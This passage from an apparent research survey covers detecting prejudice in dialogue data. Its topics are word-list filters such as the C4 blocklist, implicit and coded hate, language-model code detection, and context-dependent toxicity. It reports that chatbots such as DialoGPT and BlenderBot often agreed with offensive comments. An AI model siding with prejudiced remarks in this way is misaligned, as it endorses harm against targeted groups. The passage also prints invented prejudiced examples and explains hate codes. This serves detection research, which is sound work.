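The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths together. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. If people write "ducking" where they would otherwise swear, its embedding should end up close to that of the swear word.

The researchers first combined six published lists, then removed duplicates, non-English words and words that are mostly harmless, which left 749 words. One of the original lists included "India" as a slur. If the researchers had left it in, the software would have searched for similar words and suggested the names of other countries.

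They then searched Twitter posts for words with a similarity of at least 0.75 to a word already on the list. People checked every suggestion and rejected 36%. The final list had between 1,006 and 1,433 words, depending on the type of embedding.

Ali and colleagues tested the lists as input for simple classifiers, so the results don't show how well the lists would work as plain filters. The "hateful" category also included posts that were merely abusive. With a random forest classifier, the longest list raised precision on hateful posts from 74% to 86% and recall from 74% to 93%. With a linear support vector machine, it raised precision from 69% to 90% but lowered recall from 77% to 70%.

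The case for updating is plausible, but one argument for it is weak. The researchers report that older classifiers fell from 90% accuracy to 76% on a newer dataset, and conclude that language had changed. But the older dataset came out in 2017 and the newer one consists of posts from 2016 and 2017, so differences in how people collected and labelled the posts seem a likelier cause.

Automatic updating also tends to add ordinary words. The researchers' final system, which combines a list with a language model, flagged the post "typical sigma behavior", which they present as one that a commercial detector had missed. "Sigma" is internet slang for a self-reliant man, and few people would call the post hateful. Each such word adds false positives, as "crazy" did in the Korean corpus. The 36% rejection rate suggests that people will have to keep checking the suggestions.

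### The C4 blocklist

The best-documented use of a word list to filter training data is in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Google researchers built it from an April 2019 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to train a language model called T5. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), they removed every page that contained even one word from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

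The list came from the stock photo company Shutterstock, which used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations, not training data. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) counts 403 words on it and quotes the company's guiding question: "What wouldn't we want to *suggest* that people look at?" A photo site has good reason not to suggest "sex" to someone who has typed two letters, but that doesn't justify removing every page containing the word from a language model's training data.

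Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the list to see what it removed. The list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million. The removed pages made up 8% of the total but held 21% of the text. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the pages that stayed.

Part of the reason may be that a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose a harmless match turns up once in every 10,000 words on average. The chance that a text of n words contains at least one is then about

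1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is 1% for 100 words and 39% for 5,000. The same applies to dialogue. A rule that deletes whole conversations will remove long ones far more often than short ones, even if the people in them are equally polite.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

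Dodge and colleagues also checked which identity terms were most likely to appear on removed pages, and found that these were words for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual". They read 50 of the removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the pages they read that mentioned either word were offensive or sexual, but the blocklist also removed the harmless ones, which a model trained on C4 most needed to learn how people ordinarily talk about being gay. It also removed far more text in some dialects than in others, as a later section describes. They recommended against using blocklists on web data at all.

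In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran the C4 list on sentences from Common Crawl that mention real people. It removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Some of this gap comes from pornography, since the Western women in the removed mentions were most often pornographic actors. A second list, derived from the Hatebase database of hateful terms, removed less than 1% of the mentions in every group, and its five most frequent matches included the innocent phrases "married to" and "of white".

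*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how much of all text about transgender people the list would remove. Two student annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the true error rate is probably lower.

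Removing so much might be worth it if the list also got rid of the hate. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) suggests that it didn't. The researchers had GPT-4o classify a million pages each from raw Common Crawl and from C4:

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Toxic hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because C4's other filters also removed a lot of junk, which raises the share of everything that remains. GPT-4o also wasn't very good at recognising hate and violence, with 73% precision and 61% recall on pages experts had labelled. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a list of mostly sexual words.

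It is hard to tell how many developers still use such lists. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones often give no details. They list ten models or model families, including GPT-4 and Claude, whose reports don't mention filtering of harmful training data.

### Word lists as a first pass

Veale thinks word lists are crude, but he argues that every system that learns from the public should have one, because even a naive filter would have caught the ethnic slurs that Tay picked up from its users. This is a fair point about the worst and plainest material. A simple filter can recognise an undisguised slur, so a developer would find it hard to justify letting one through.

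A broad list can also make sense when text is plentiful, though it would remove too much from a dataset of a few thousand conversations. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model made by further training an existing model. Its developer dropped every document that contained a listed word, and knowingly listed ambiguous words such as "zak", which is an insult but also the ordinary word for a bag. Clean text mattered more for this purpose than keeping every document, but the developer planned to add other methods, such as classifiers, in later versions.

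A keyword filter can flag conversations for review instead of removing them. The list can then be broad, because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false positive and keep the conversation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows how to set a target for such a list, although its subject is text about misbehaving AI and its list removed documents directly. The researchers labelled 529 documents, 230 of which contained the text they wanted to remove. They aimed for a list that would catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. A list will usually do worse on new documents than on those used to build it, so it is better to keep some labelled examples aside for testing.

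Whatever happens to the matches, reviewers can't recover what the list never flagged. If they see only the matches, the recall of the whole process is

recall of the list × share of real cases among the matches that reviewers recognise.

Suppose a keyword list catches 30% of the discriminatory turns in a corpus, and reviewers who read only the flagged turns recognise 90% of those. Together they find 27%, and better reviewers could raise that only to 30%. This limit hardly matters for profanity, because a good list can catch most of it. When the target is prejudice, turns that don't match the list need another detector, and somebody should read a random sample of the turns that neither one flags.

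## Prejudice expressed without a slur

The Korean messenger corpus includes the remark that China is really dirty. No word list would have caught it, but readers understand the insult because they know what calling a country dirty implies about the people who live there. Implicit hate leaves part of its meaning unstated, and any reader with ordinary knowledge of the world can fill it in.

Understanding coded language requires knowing the particular code, which need not be hateful. For example, some people on social media write "accountant" to mean a sex worker, which readers couldn't infer from the word's ordinary meaning.

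Researchers don't always distinguish prejudice that must be inferred from prejudice expressed in code. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, define implicit hate as "coded or indirect language" that disparages people for a protected trait, which covers both. But the two require different fixes, because better reasoning can help a detector that misses an inference but can't supply the information needed to recognize a code.

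The examples below are invented.

| Form | Example | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype stated as fact | "Old people don't learn new software." | They are all like this, so training one is a waste of money. |
| Loaded question | "Why do immigrants never bother to learn the language?" | They don't learn it, and the reason is laziness. |
| Irony | "Oh good, a woman driver. We'll be there by Christmas." | The speaker isn't pleased, because women drive badly. |
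| Metaphor | "This street was a garden before the weeds moved in." | The new neighbours are the weeds, and someone should pull them out. |
| Euphemism | "We'd prefer a tenant who suits the character of the building." | People of the applicant's ethnicity don't suit it. |
| Dog whistle | "The globalists have bought another newspaper." | "Globalists" means Jews, who secretly control the press. |

A dog whistle is an expression that sounds innocent to most people but has a specific meaning for an in-group. It is the only form in the table that depends on a code, although a euphemism can become a code if enough people repeat it. All six forms allow the speaker to deny prejudice. The landlord can claim to have meant noisy tenants, and some people who complain about globalists do mean free trade.

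### Latent Hatred and ToxiGen

Much of the research on implicit hate builds on two English datasets. For one of them, Latent Hatred, ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from accounts where they expected to find a lot of implicit hate. They took eight ideologies of American hate groups from a report by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, and chose the three most-followed Twitter accounts for each. These accounts had posted 4.7 million tweets between 2015 and 2017. The researchers kept tweets containing words typical of each ideology, then used a classifier and two word lists to remove the openly hateful ones.

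Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet, and the majority decided its label. They found 4,909 tweets with implicit hate, 13,291 without hate, and 933 openly hateful tweets that the filters had missed.

Sorting the implicit tweets into kinds was harder. Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time, so the team trained three research assistants to do it. After the team discarded tweets that the assistants didn't consider hateful, 4,153 remained. The largest group (35%) was "white grievance", the claim that white people are the real victims of racism. Incitement, which includes praise for Nazism and boasts about the strength of the writer's own group, made up 28%. Stereotypes and misinformation made up 25%, and irony only 3%. The team then added more examples of the rare kinds, bringing the total to 6,346.

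Two annotators also wrote down whom each tweet targeted and what it implied. In one tweet, the writer found it strange that Black people only seem to thrive in white countries. An annotator wrote the implication as "black people can't survive without white people". These statements correspond to the last column of the table above, and a developer can use them to train a model to explain why a text is hateful.

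The proportions reflect who wrote the tweets. The Korean friends in the messenger corpus would be very unlikely to express so much white grievance, so a classifier trained on hate groups' tweets may do badly on casual remarks between friends.

The best classifier that ElSherief and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of 70%, compared with 55% for Perspective API. The researchers also read 100 hateful tweets that the classifier missed. Only 15% contained coded symbols, such as the triple brackets that antisemites put around a word to mark someone as Jewish. Far more depended on inference, including the 19% in which the prejudice lay in the link between two statements. In "I like him and he's white", for example, the "and" suggests that one explains the other.

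The classifier also wrongly flagged harmless tweets that mentioned Jews or Black people. This is a common fault because in many datasets, most texts that mention a minority are hateful. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A classifier can learn from such data to treat the word "Jewish" as a sign of hate.

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to correct this in *ToxiGen*, a dataset of statements written by the language model GPT-3, with roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones about each of 13 groups. For each group, they collected harmless sentences from blogs and news articles, and implicitly hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 several sentences of one type, and it usually continued with a similar one. They read many of the results, added the best to their examples and repeated the process. For a small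 part of the dataset, they also steered GPT-3 towards sentences that an existing classifier would misjudge.

The result was 274,186 statements, 98.2% of them without swear words or slurs. People checked only a small part, so most statements were labelled according to their prompt, with those generated from toxic examples counted as toxic. In a test with 125 prompts, raters agreed with 95.2% of the harmless labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones, even without the steering. If that small test is typical, about a third of the statements labelled toxic are not toxic.

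Training on ToxiGen still helped. The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one (guessing gets 0.5). On three datasets of human writing, the AUC of a classifier called HateBERT rose from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71. On ToxiGen's own test set, it rose from 0.57 to 0.96. This much larger gain suggests that the classifier partly learned features of GPT-3's writing.

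### How well current models spot codes

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) tested whether a language model finds more coded terms if its prompt explains how people make them. The paper sorts the terms into 11 mechanisms, including altered spellings that defeat keyword filters, sound-alikes ("not see" for "Nazi"), ordinary words with a new meaning ("accountant") and emojis whose names sound like another word (a juice carton for "Jews"). Another mechanism is ciphers such as 1312, whose digits give the alphabet positions of the letters in ACAB, an anti-police slogan.

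Two annotators labelled 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts from October 2025 to May 2026. They decided whether each post contained a code before assigning a mechanism, so a post could count even if its code fit none of the listed mechanisms. They found codes in 44.8% of the posts, a high share because part of the sample came from searches for likely codes.

Three language models then looked for the codes, with and without the list of mechanisms in the prompt:

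| Model | Precision without list | Precision with list | Recall without list | Recall with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 86% | 60% | 77% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 82% | 72% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 85% | 86% | 67% | 73% |

The list helped all three models find more codes, with little loss of precision. On posts with ciphers and similar systems, for example, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 59% to 95%. But a list has to be broad to help. GPT-5.4 was less accurate with two of the four older lists that the researchers tried than with no list.

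Many of these codes concern sex, drugs or suicide, and people also use codes to discuss painful subjects without a platform hiding their posts. A dataset maker looking for hate would therefore need a second step to judge whether the decoded text is hateful. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest separating decoding from judging in this way but didn't test it.

Coded language is harder to find when it is rare. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps, where some customers disguise their complaints. In the title's example, *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") sounds like *bao chi* (literally "newspaper eat") when spoken quickly. Few of these reviews involve hate, but detecting them requires the same ability to recover a hidden meaning.

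The researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found codes in only 19 (0.35%). They then searched a much larger collection for known codes, added any new ones to the search list and repeated this until they found no more. The final dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall at 92%, with 67% precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 was more balanced, with 79% recall and 77% precision.

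These precision figures would be much lower on ordinary reviews. On this dataset, Gemini's results imply about 828 correct flags and 408 false ones, so it wrongly flagged about 6% of the 6,844 reviews without codes. At the same error rates, 10,000 ordinary restaurant reviews would produce about

- 35 × 0.92 = 32 correct flags
- 9,965 × 0.06 = 598 false flags

and precision would drop to about 5%. The real figure may be somewhat better, because the dataset includes reviews that looked coded to the search but weren't. Even so, someone would have to read many harmless reviews to find each coded one.

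### When positive words hide an insult

Some remarks need no code and still defeat a detector. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, argue that comments differ in what a detector has to find out, and that it should treat them accordingly. Their system, FAID, first sorts each comment into one of three groups:

1. "Shallow" comments have a meaning that is plain on the surface. A small, fast model judges them.
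2. "Targeted" comments allude to a person, place or event. A large language model writes an explanation of the allusion, and a smaller model judges the comment and explanation together.
3. "Context-dependent" comments are ambiguous without background. A large language model guesses the missing context using a set of written rules, which the system has revised after working through labelled examples.

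FAID was 2.8 to 8.4 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 alone on all four test datasets, two in English and two in Chinese. Its lead over the best competing method was sometimes too small to mean much. On one Chinese dataset, the lead was 0.7 points, while FAID's results had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs.

For targeted comments, the researchers also trained the smaller model on the test comments, using the model's own predictions as labels. This training didn't use the correct labels, but FAID may do less well on comments it hasn't been trained on. This matters less for someone cleaning a finished corpus, because they could train the model on that corpus in the same way.

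The sorting mainly saves time. On three of the four datasets, the elaborate method for context-dependent comments was also more accurate on shallow ones, but it took seconds or tens of seconds per comment instead of a few hundredths of a second.

Wang and colleagues describe a Chinese comment that says a woman was promoted so fast that she "must really know how to communicate with male bosses". Annotators labelled it hateful, but FAID classified it as harmless. The researchers attribute the error to the comment's positive workplace words, such as "promotion".

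Taken literally, the comment praises a woman's career and her communication skills. Three details make it an insult. "Must" shows that the speaker is guessing why she was promoted. The speaker leaves out the obvious explanation, that she is good at her job. The speaker also mentions that her bosses are male, which would be irrelevant unless her sex had something to do with the promotion. A reader who knows the stereotype that women get ahead by flirting or sleeping with their bosses will understand the comment as suggesting that she did so. If it said "difficult customers" instead of "male bosses", it would be a compliment.

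A detector therefore has to know the stereotype and notice that one word has no innocent reason to be there. Counting positive and negative words is misleading here, because the politeness is part of the insult. Even a careful reader can't be certain, because a colleague might say the same thing sincerely about a company whose male bosses rarely listen to women.

Another failure shows that better reasoning can't supply the context missing from a sentence judged on its own. Annotators labelled "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as hateful, apparently because it alludes to the persecution of minorities in camps. FAID classified it as harmless, and most people would too if they saw only that sentence, which could come from a letter to parents about a summer camp.

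### When a harmless sentence looks coded

For *Evaluation of Language Model Robustness Using Implicit Unethical Data*, Kim, Jung and Kim (2023) collected 1,021 prejudiced Korean remarks that contained no openly offensive words. GPT-3.5, an early chat model, recognised 815 of them and missed 206.

The researchers then rewrote those 815 remarks, replacing some letters with similar-looking characters, as Korean internet users do to avoid filters. GPT-3.5 still judged every one unsafe. The researchers also rewrote 122 harmless sentences in the same way, including one that means "But most of them were kind." GPT-3.5 had judged all 122 safe in their original form, but it called 118 of the rewritten versions unsafe.

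GPT-3.5 had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of bad intentions. This catches all disguised prejudice but misclassifies nearly everything else written that way. To classify the sentence about kind people correctly, a detector has to restore the normal spelling and then consider only its meaning. Newer models may well do this better, but the experiment shows that anyone testing a detector on disguised hate should include harmless sentences with the same disguise.

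Adding a cheerful emoji made GPT-3.5 accept 170 of the 815 prejudiced remarks, and adding a negative one made it reject 101 of the 122 harmless sentences.

Dialect can be mistaken for coded language. While labelling the Chinese reviews, Wan and colleagues found an expression, 里格楞, that looked like a code based on sound. It was Beijing dialect for "pull strings", used in its ordinary sense. They define coded language as intentionally disguised, which excludes dialect and jargon even when outsiders find them puzzling. A detector can't detect the writer's intention, but it can avoid this mistake if it recognises the dialect.

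### Definitions and background knowledge

Developers can supply some of the missing knowledge in the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. The study used reports of incidents rather than hateful messages, so its results apply only indirectly to dialogue data. The models it tested, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.2 3B, are also old now.

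GPT-4o classified 4,410 reports of antisemitic incidents at American universities by type. When the prompt defined each type, the model's F1 score rose from 62% to 75% for traditional antisemitic images and myths, and from 57% to 74% for expressions of a wish to kill Jews. The definitions didn't help with more physical incidents, such as damage to property, where the score fell from 67% to 63%, probably because a model has little need for a definition to recognise these.

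One report described a chalked message saying "Ye was Right", a reference to antisemitic remarks by Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West. GPT-4o recognised the message as antisemitic without definitions, but it identified the endorsement of old myths about Jews only when it was given definitions. The report explained the reference to Ye's remarks, but a chat log might contain only the three words, and the detector would have to recognise the reference without an explanation.

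Definitions can also make a model flag more harmless text. The researchers had GPT-4o write harmless reports about events such as Passover meals and Jewish folk dance classes. Llama labeled 1.6% of the reports antisemitic without definitions and 13.4% with definitions. GPT-4o made no mistakes, but it had written the reports itself, and events like these are easy to distinguish from an attack.

GPT-4o did much worse on 224 real articles from student newspapers, which the researchers had selected for words related to Jews, Israel, Palestine and Gaza. Experts found antisemitic incidents in 19 of them. With definitions in the prompt, GPT-4o had 27% precision and 53% recall, which works out to 37 flagged articles, 10 of them correctly flagged. Tests of a detector for prejudice against a particular group should therefore include plenty of harmless text about that group, preferably written by people.

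### How quickly codes go out of date

None of these researchers measured how long a code lasts. Firoozfar and colleagues note that users can replace a code once others recognise it. Wan and colleagues describe a trade-off between spreading a code and hiding its meaning. A funny, easily understood code spreads widely but hides less as more people understand it, while an obscure code hides its meaning better but is hard even for its intended readers to understand.

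Their reviews contain 184 different codes, 111 of which appear only once. The most common, a playful spelling of a Chinese grammatical word, appears 102 times. A list of codes from one batch of text will therefore miss many of those in the next. This doesn't show that most codes fall out of use quickly, since many of the 111 may have been jokes that nobody else used.

Firoozfar and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on part of their posts and tested them on posts found with different search terms. Both got about 68% right, compared with 55% for always answering "no code". The language models, given only four examples, got between 77% and 84%, depending on the model and prompt. Some of that gap must come from the classifiers being simpler, but it fits the idea that a model with broad knowledge handles unfamiliar codes better. A description of how people make codes should stay useful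 for longer than a list of codes, though it won't help with a phrase like "Ye was Right", which gets its meaning from an event.

The codes in a finished corpus date from when people wrote the messages. The tweets in Latent Hatred are from 2015 to 2017, and the Chinese reviews end in 2022. A detector that covers only this year's codes may miss those from 2016. It may also mistake ordinary phrases for codes, since "Ye was right" in a chat from 2016 could be about an album. A dataset maker who keeps a list of codes should record when each came into use and compare that with the date of the conversation.

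## When only the conversation reveals the prejudice

A detector can't judge some turns, such as the remark about camp facilities, without reading what came before. A turn is context-dependent if its correct label changes when the reader sees the earlier turns:

label(turn alone) ≠ label(turn, given the earlier turns)

Needing context to see that a turn is prejudiced is narrower than needing context to understand it. "She said no" is unclear on its own, but it is usually harmless whether or not the reader knows who she is.

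In the simplest case, someone agrees with a prejudiced remark. Suppose a manager mentions that a deaf woman has applied for a sales job. A colleague replies, "Don't bother, deaf people can't sell." The manager answers, "Yes, exactly," which would be harmless on its own.

A judgement can also build up over several turns without anyone stating it. One person writes, "Three people were late with their reports again." Another asks, "The three from Lagos?" The first replies, "You only needed one guess." By the end, both speakers have agreed that Nigerians are unreliable. Many discriminatory remarks in the Korean messenger corpus spanned several messages, so a dataset maker has to decide whether to label the last turn or the whole exchange. That choice affects what to remove later.

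Context can also show that a hateful-looking turn is harmless. Someone writes, "A man shouted at me at the bus stop." A friend asks, "What did he say?" The answer is "Go back where you came from", a quotation without quotation marks. Counter-speech, which argues against hate, is also easy to misread. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reply accusing someone of "innate bigotry and racism". Of the annotators who saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic. None of those who also saw the comment it answered did. That comment claimed that a group of newcomers had ruined the environment in their own country and were coming to do the same again.

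### Agreement with offensive remarks

Agreement is the best-studied of these cases, mostly because early chatbots agreed so often. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) built a dataset called ToxiChat from 2,000 Reddit threads written in 2019. They had two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, add a reply to each thread. Five crowd workers then marked which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with the earlier ones. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it.

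Reddit users' replies agreed with offensive comments 41.62% of the time and with safe comments only 12.89% of the time. The two models that Baheti and colleagues tested were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The researchers suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't reply, so the replies come from people who share its view. The exact percentages don't apply to Reddit as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included many offensive threads and required only two of five annotators' votes for a label. But when they ran classifiers on five million threads, they again found that users agreed more with offensive comments than with safe ones, by a factor of three.

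Cleaner training data didn't stop models from agreeing with offensive comments. DialoGPT still did so after its developers removed threads containing offensive phrases, though only 3.35% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of Reddit users' offensive replies. BlenderBot had extra training on polite conversations. In a human evaluation, it was the least offensive of four models but agreed with offensive comments most often (26% of replies), and it tended to begin these replies with "I know right?"

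*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiaSafety, a dataset for testing whether detectors could find replies like these. It has about 11,500 pairs, each made up of one turn and the reply to it. The pairs came from Reddit, existing datasets and chatbots that the researchers prompted with turns they had collected. Crowd workers first judged each reply alone, and the researchers kept only those that looked safe, so the unsafe replies in DiaSafety are unsafe only because of the turn before them.

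Two of the dataset's five categories concern prejudice or toxicity towards others: agreeing with a toxic remark and expressing a biased opinion, such as replying to someone who mentions a flight over Cape Verde by betting that the people there are lazy. The other three cover insults to the user, unqualified medical advice and replies that ignore a risk to the user's health.

The researchers then tested existing detectors. The two dialogue classifiers in the table come from earlier projects in which people tried to trick a detector or a chatbot.

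| Detector | F1 on unsafe replies, reply only | F1 on unsafe replies, with the previous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Perspective API | 11.5% | 57.7% |
| Detoxify | 9.9% | 56.9% |
| Build it Break it Fix it classifier | not tested | 55.9% |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue classifier | not tested | 61.8% |
| Classifier trained on DiaSafety | not tested | 84.7% |

The scores in the first column are very low partly because Sun and colleagues had removed every reply that looked unsafe on its own. The improvement in the second column is less impressive than it looks because the researchers joined the two turns, so Perspective could score a pair as toxic because of the first turn, whatever the reply was. Perspective's F1 on safe replies fell from 70.2% to 58.8%.

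A version of the trained classifier that also named the category shows more clearly how much context helps. Including the previous turn in its input raised its F1 on biased opinions from 48.6% to 66.0%, and on agreement with toxic remarks from 80.9% to 94.5%. The 80.9% is surprisingly high for a model given only the reply, probably because the labels in this category came from another classifier that detected signs of agreement in the replies. A model could therefore do well by recognising phrases like "I agree", without any information about whether the remark before them was toxic.

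### Expressing prejudice and discussing it

A conversation about prejudice uses much of the same vocabulary as a prejudiced conversation. Zhou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems*, designed the labels of their CDial-Bias dataset to separate the two. They collected 28,343 pairs of questions and replies from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, by searching for words related to race, gender, region and occupation. At least three annotators answered four questions about each reply:

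1. Can a reader understand it without the question it answers?
2. Does it express a generalisation about a group, discuss bias as a topic, or do neither? (If neither, the labelling stops here.)
3. Which group does it concern?
4. Is its attitude biased, neutral or opposed to bias?

The second and fourth answers are independent, because someone can discuss discrimination calmly and fairly, or to sneer at people who complain about it. The attitude a reply expresses can also depend on the question. One reply, which the annotators labelled biased, states that research staff at universities are all men and teaching staff are all women. On its own, this is a false claim about staffing. But the question was whether female students get better grades, and as an answer to that, the reply suggests that women are good at coursework and men at original research.

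Of the replies, 7,233 were biased, 8,307 were neutral and only 454 opposed bias, while the rest were irrelevant. The biased group is probably too large, since one annotator's vote was enough to put a reply in it.

All three datasets are now mainly of historical interest as tests of detectors, because the classifiers and chatbots in these studies are obsolete. DiaSafety and CDial-Bias also include only one earlier turn, so they can't test whether a detector can identify a judgement that builds up over a conversation.

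### What a comment implies in its thread

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, June 2026) presents a newer dataset with longer conversations and more detailed labels. The dataset contains Reddit comments in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch, and annotators recorded what each toxic comment implies.

One thread is about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. A user asks why Ukrainians think it is okay to protest in a country that isn't theirs, and another user objects. In the seventh comment, the first user contrasts a crime that everyone recognises with "cultural imperialism". The annotators recorded that this comment accuses Ukrainians of bad behaviour, although neither it nor the comment just before it mentions them. A detector given only one earlier comment would therefore lack the information to identify the target.

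Annotators first decided whether a comment might be toxic, whether it was counter-speech, and whether it was toxic only because of rude words. If it had a toxic implication, they wrote this down in a sentence and then labelled its parts:

| Part | What the annotators recorded |
|---|---|
| Subject | The person or group concerned, and their role in the conversation |
| Content | A situation, a quality or a behaviour, and whether it is positive or negative |
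| Comparison | Any other person or group that the comment compares the subject with |
| Time | Past, present or future |
| Manner | Whether the comment is sarcastic or relies on a known stereotype |
| Attitudes | Whether the writer believes the claim, wants it to be true and takes responsibility for it, whether the public would believe or want it, and whether an expert would believe it |

Annotators also marked the words that pointed to the subject, the comparison and the content. Combinations of these labels can reproduce the categories in other datasets. A threat, for example, is a negative future situation that the writer intends to bring about. The attitudes help identify toxic claims that are flattering, such as that one nationality has a higher IQ than others. A higher IQ is a positive quality, but the claim counts as toxic because an expert wouldn't believe it.

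The comments came from a collection of almost 4.5 million, posted under 31,000 Reddit posts about events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Schouten and colleagues split the discussions into sub-threads, chains of four to ten comments in which each replies to the one before. They aimed for five comments in each, because annotators couldn't be expected to read dozens of comments to label one. They used GPT-4o to classify the comments in context and kept only the sub-threads it classified as toxic, about 10% of the total. Three fluent speakers of each language labelled a test set of 2,918 comments, and GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 more for training.

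The 10% is not an estimate of how much hate there is on Reddit, because the posts were about contentious events and language models tend to flag too much. The researchers assumed that this over-flagging would keep most of the real toxicity in the dataset, but they didn't check the discarded threads. Any subtle exchange that GPT-4o missed at this stage never reached the test set, so the results below may overstate how well GPT-4o performs.

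GPT-4o got an average F1 of 77% for deciding whether a comment might be toxic, compared with 50% for guessing according to how common each answer was. XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller model that learned from GPT-4o's labels, got 67%. Explaining the toxicity was harder. The researchers compared GPT-4o's description of what was implied with those of the annotators for 47 English comments:

- 10 matched an annotator's description exactly.
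- 13 matched with a small difference.
- 10 didn't match any annotator's description.
- In the other 14 cases, GPT-4o found no implication.

Human annotators also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 on whether a comment might be toxic and only 0.03 on whether it used a stereotype. But many of the disagreements in the 47 comments arose because annotators described different implications that were all present. One comment about the earthquake in Turkey, for instance, mentioned both divine punishment of Muslims and the president's conduct. A detector can therefore give a correct answer that differs from an annotator's.

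Schouten and colleagues always gave the models the thread, so their results don't show how much it helped.

### Does context change the label?

Researchers who compared labels made with and without context have mostly found that context changes few of them. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), annotators judged 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and context changed 13 of the labels. Xenos and colleagues followed up with 10,000 online comments. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examined about 8,000 tweets that another team had labelled twice.

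| Study | Context shown | Labels that changed | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxicity Detection* | Post title and previous comment | 5.2% | Towards toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | Previous comment | 5.3% | Towards harmless |
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | One to five previous tweets | 12% | Towards harmless |

The disagreement about direction may not mean much, since the first study's result rests on nine comments that became toxic and four that became harmless. In the tweet study, one of the researchers read all 1,070 tweets whose labels had changed and judged that 55% of them needed context. The researcher attributed most of the others to annotators' mistakes and found the rest unclear. The tweets that needed context make up about 7% of all the tweets, which is close to the other two figures.

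Context has also done little for many classifiers. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained four models on English and Danish posts, with and without the post each one replied to. With context, the best model's average F1 over three tasks rose from 81.6% to 82.0%, but another model got two points worse. In earlier studies reviewed in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), context sometimes made no difference or lowered performance, and sometimes added two to six points.

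These findings are compatible with the large gains on DiaSafety. Sun and colleagues chose replies that needed context, while an ordinary sample consists mostly of turns that don't. Suppose 5% of turns are context-dependent, and showing the earlier turns raises a detector's accuracy on them from 40% to 80%. If the extra text also distracts the detector, so that its accuracy on the other turns falls from 90% to 88%, the overall change is

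0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 2 = 0.1 percentage points.

The detector has become far better at the cases that context was supposed to solve, but the average hardly shows it. Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained one classifier with the questions and one without:

| Replies in CDial-Bias | F1 with the question | F1 without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable alone | 67.8% | 70.4% |
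| Need the question | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| All | 63.1% | 63.0% |

Zhou and colleagues found that readers can't fully understand about 39% of the replies in CDial-Bias without the question. That is much more than the 5% to 7% above, but for many of these replies the question wouldn't change the label.

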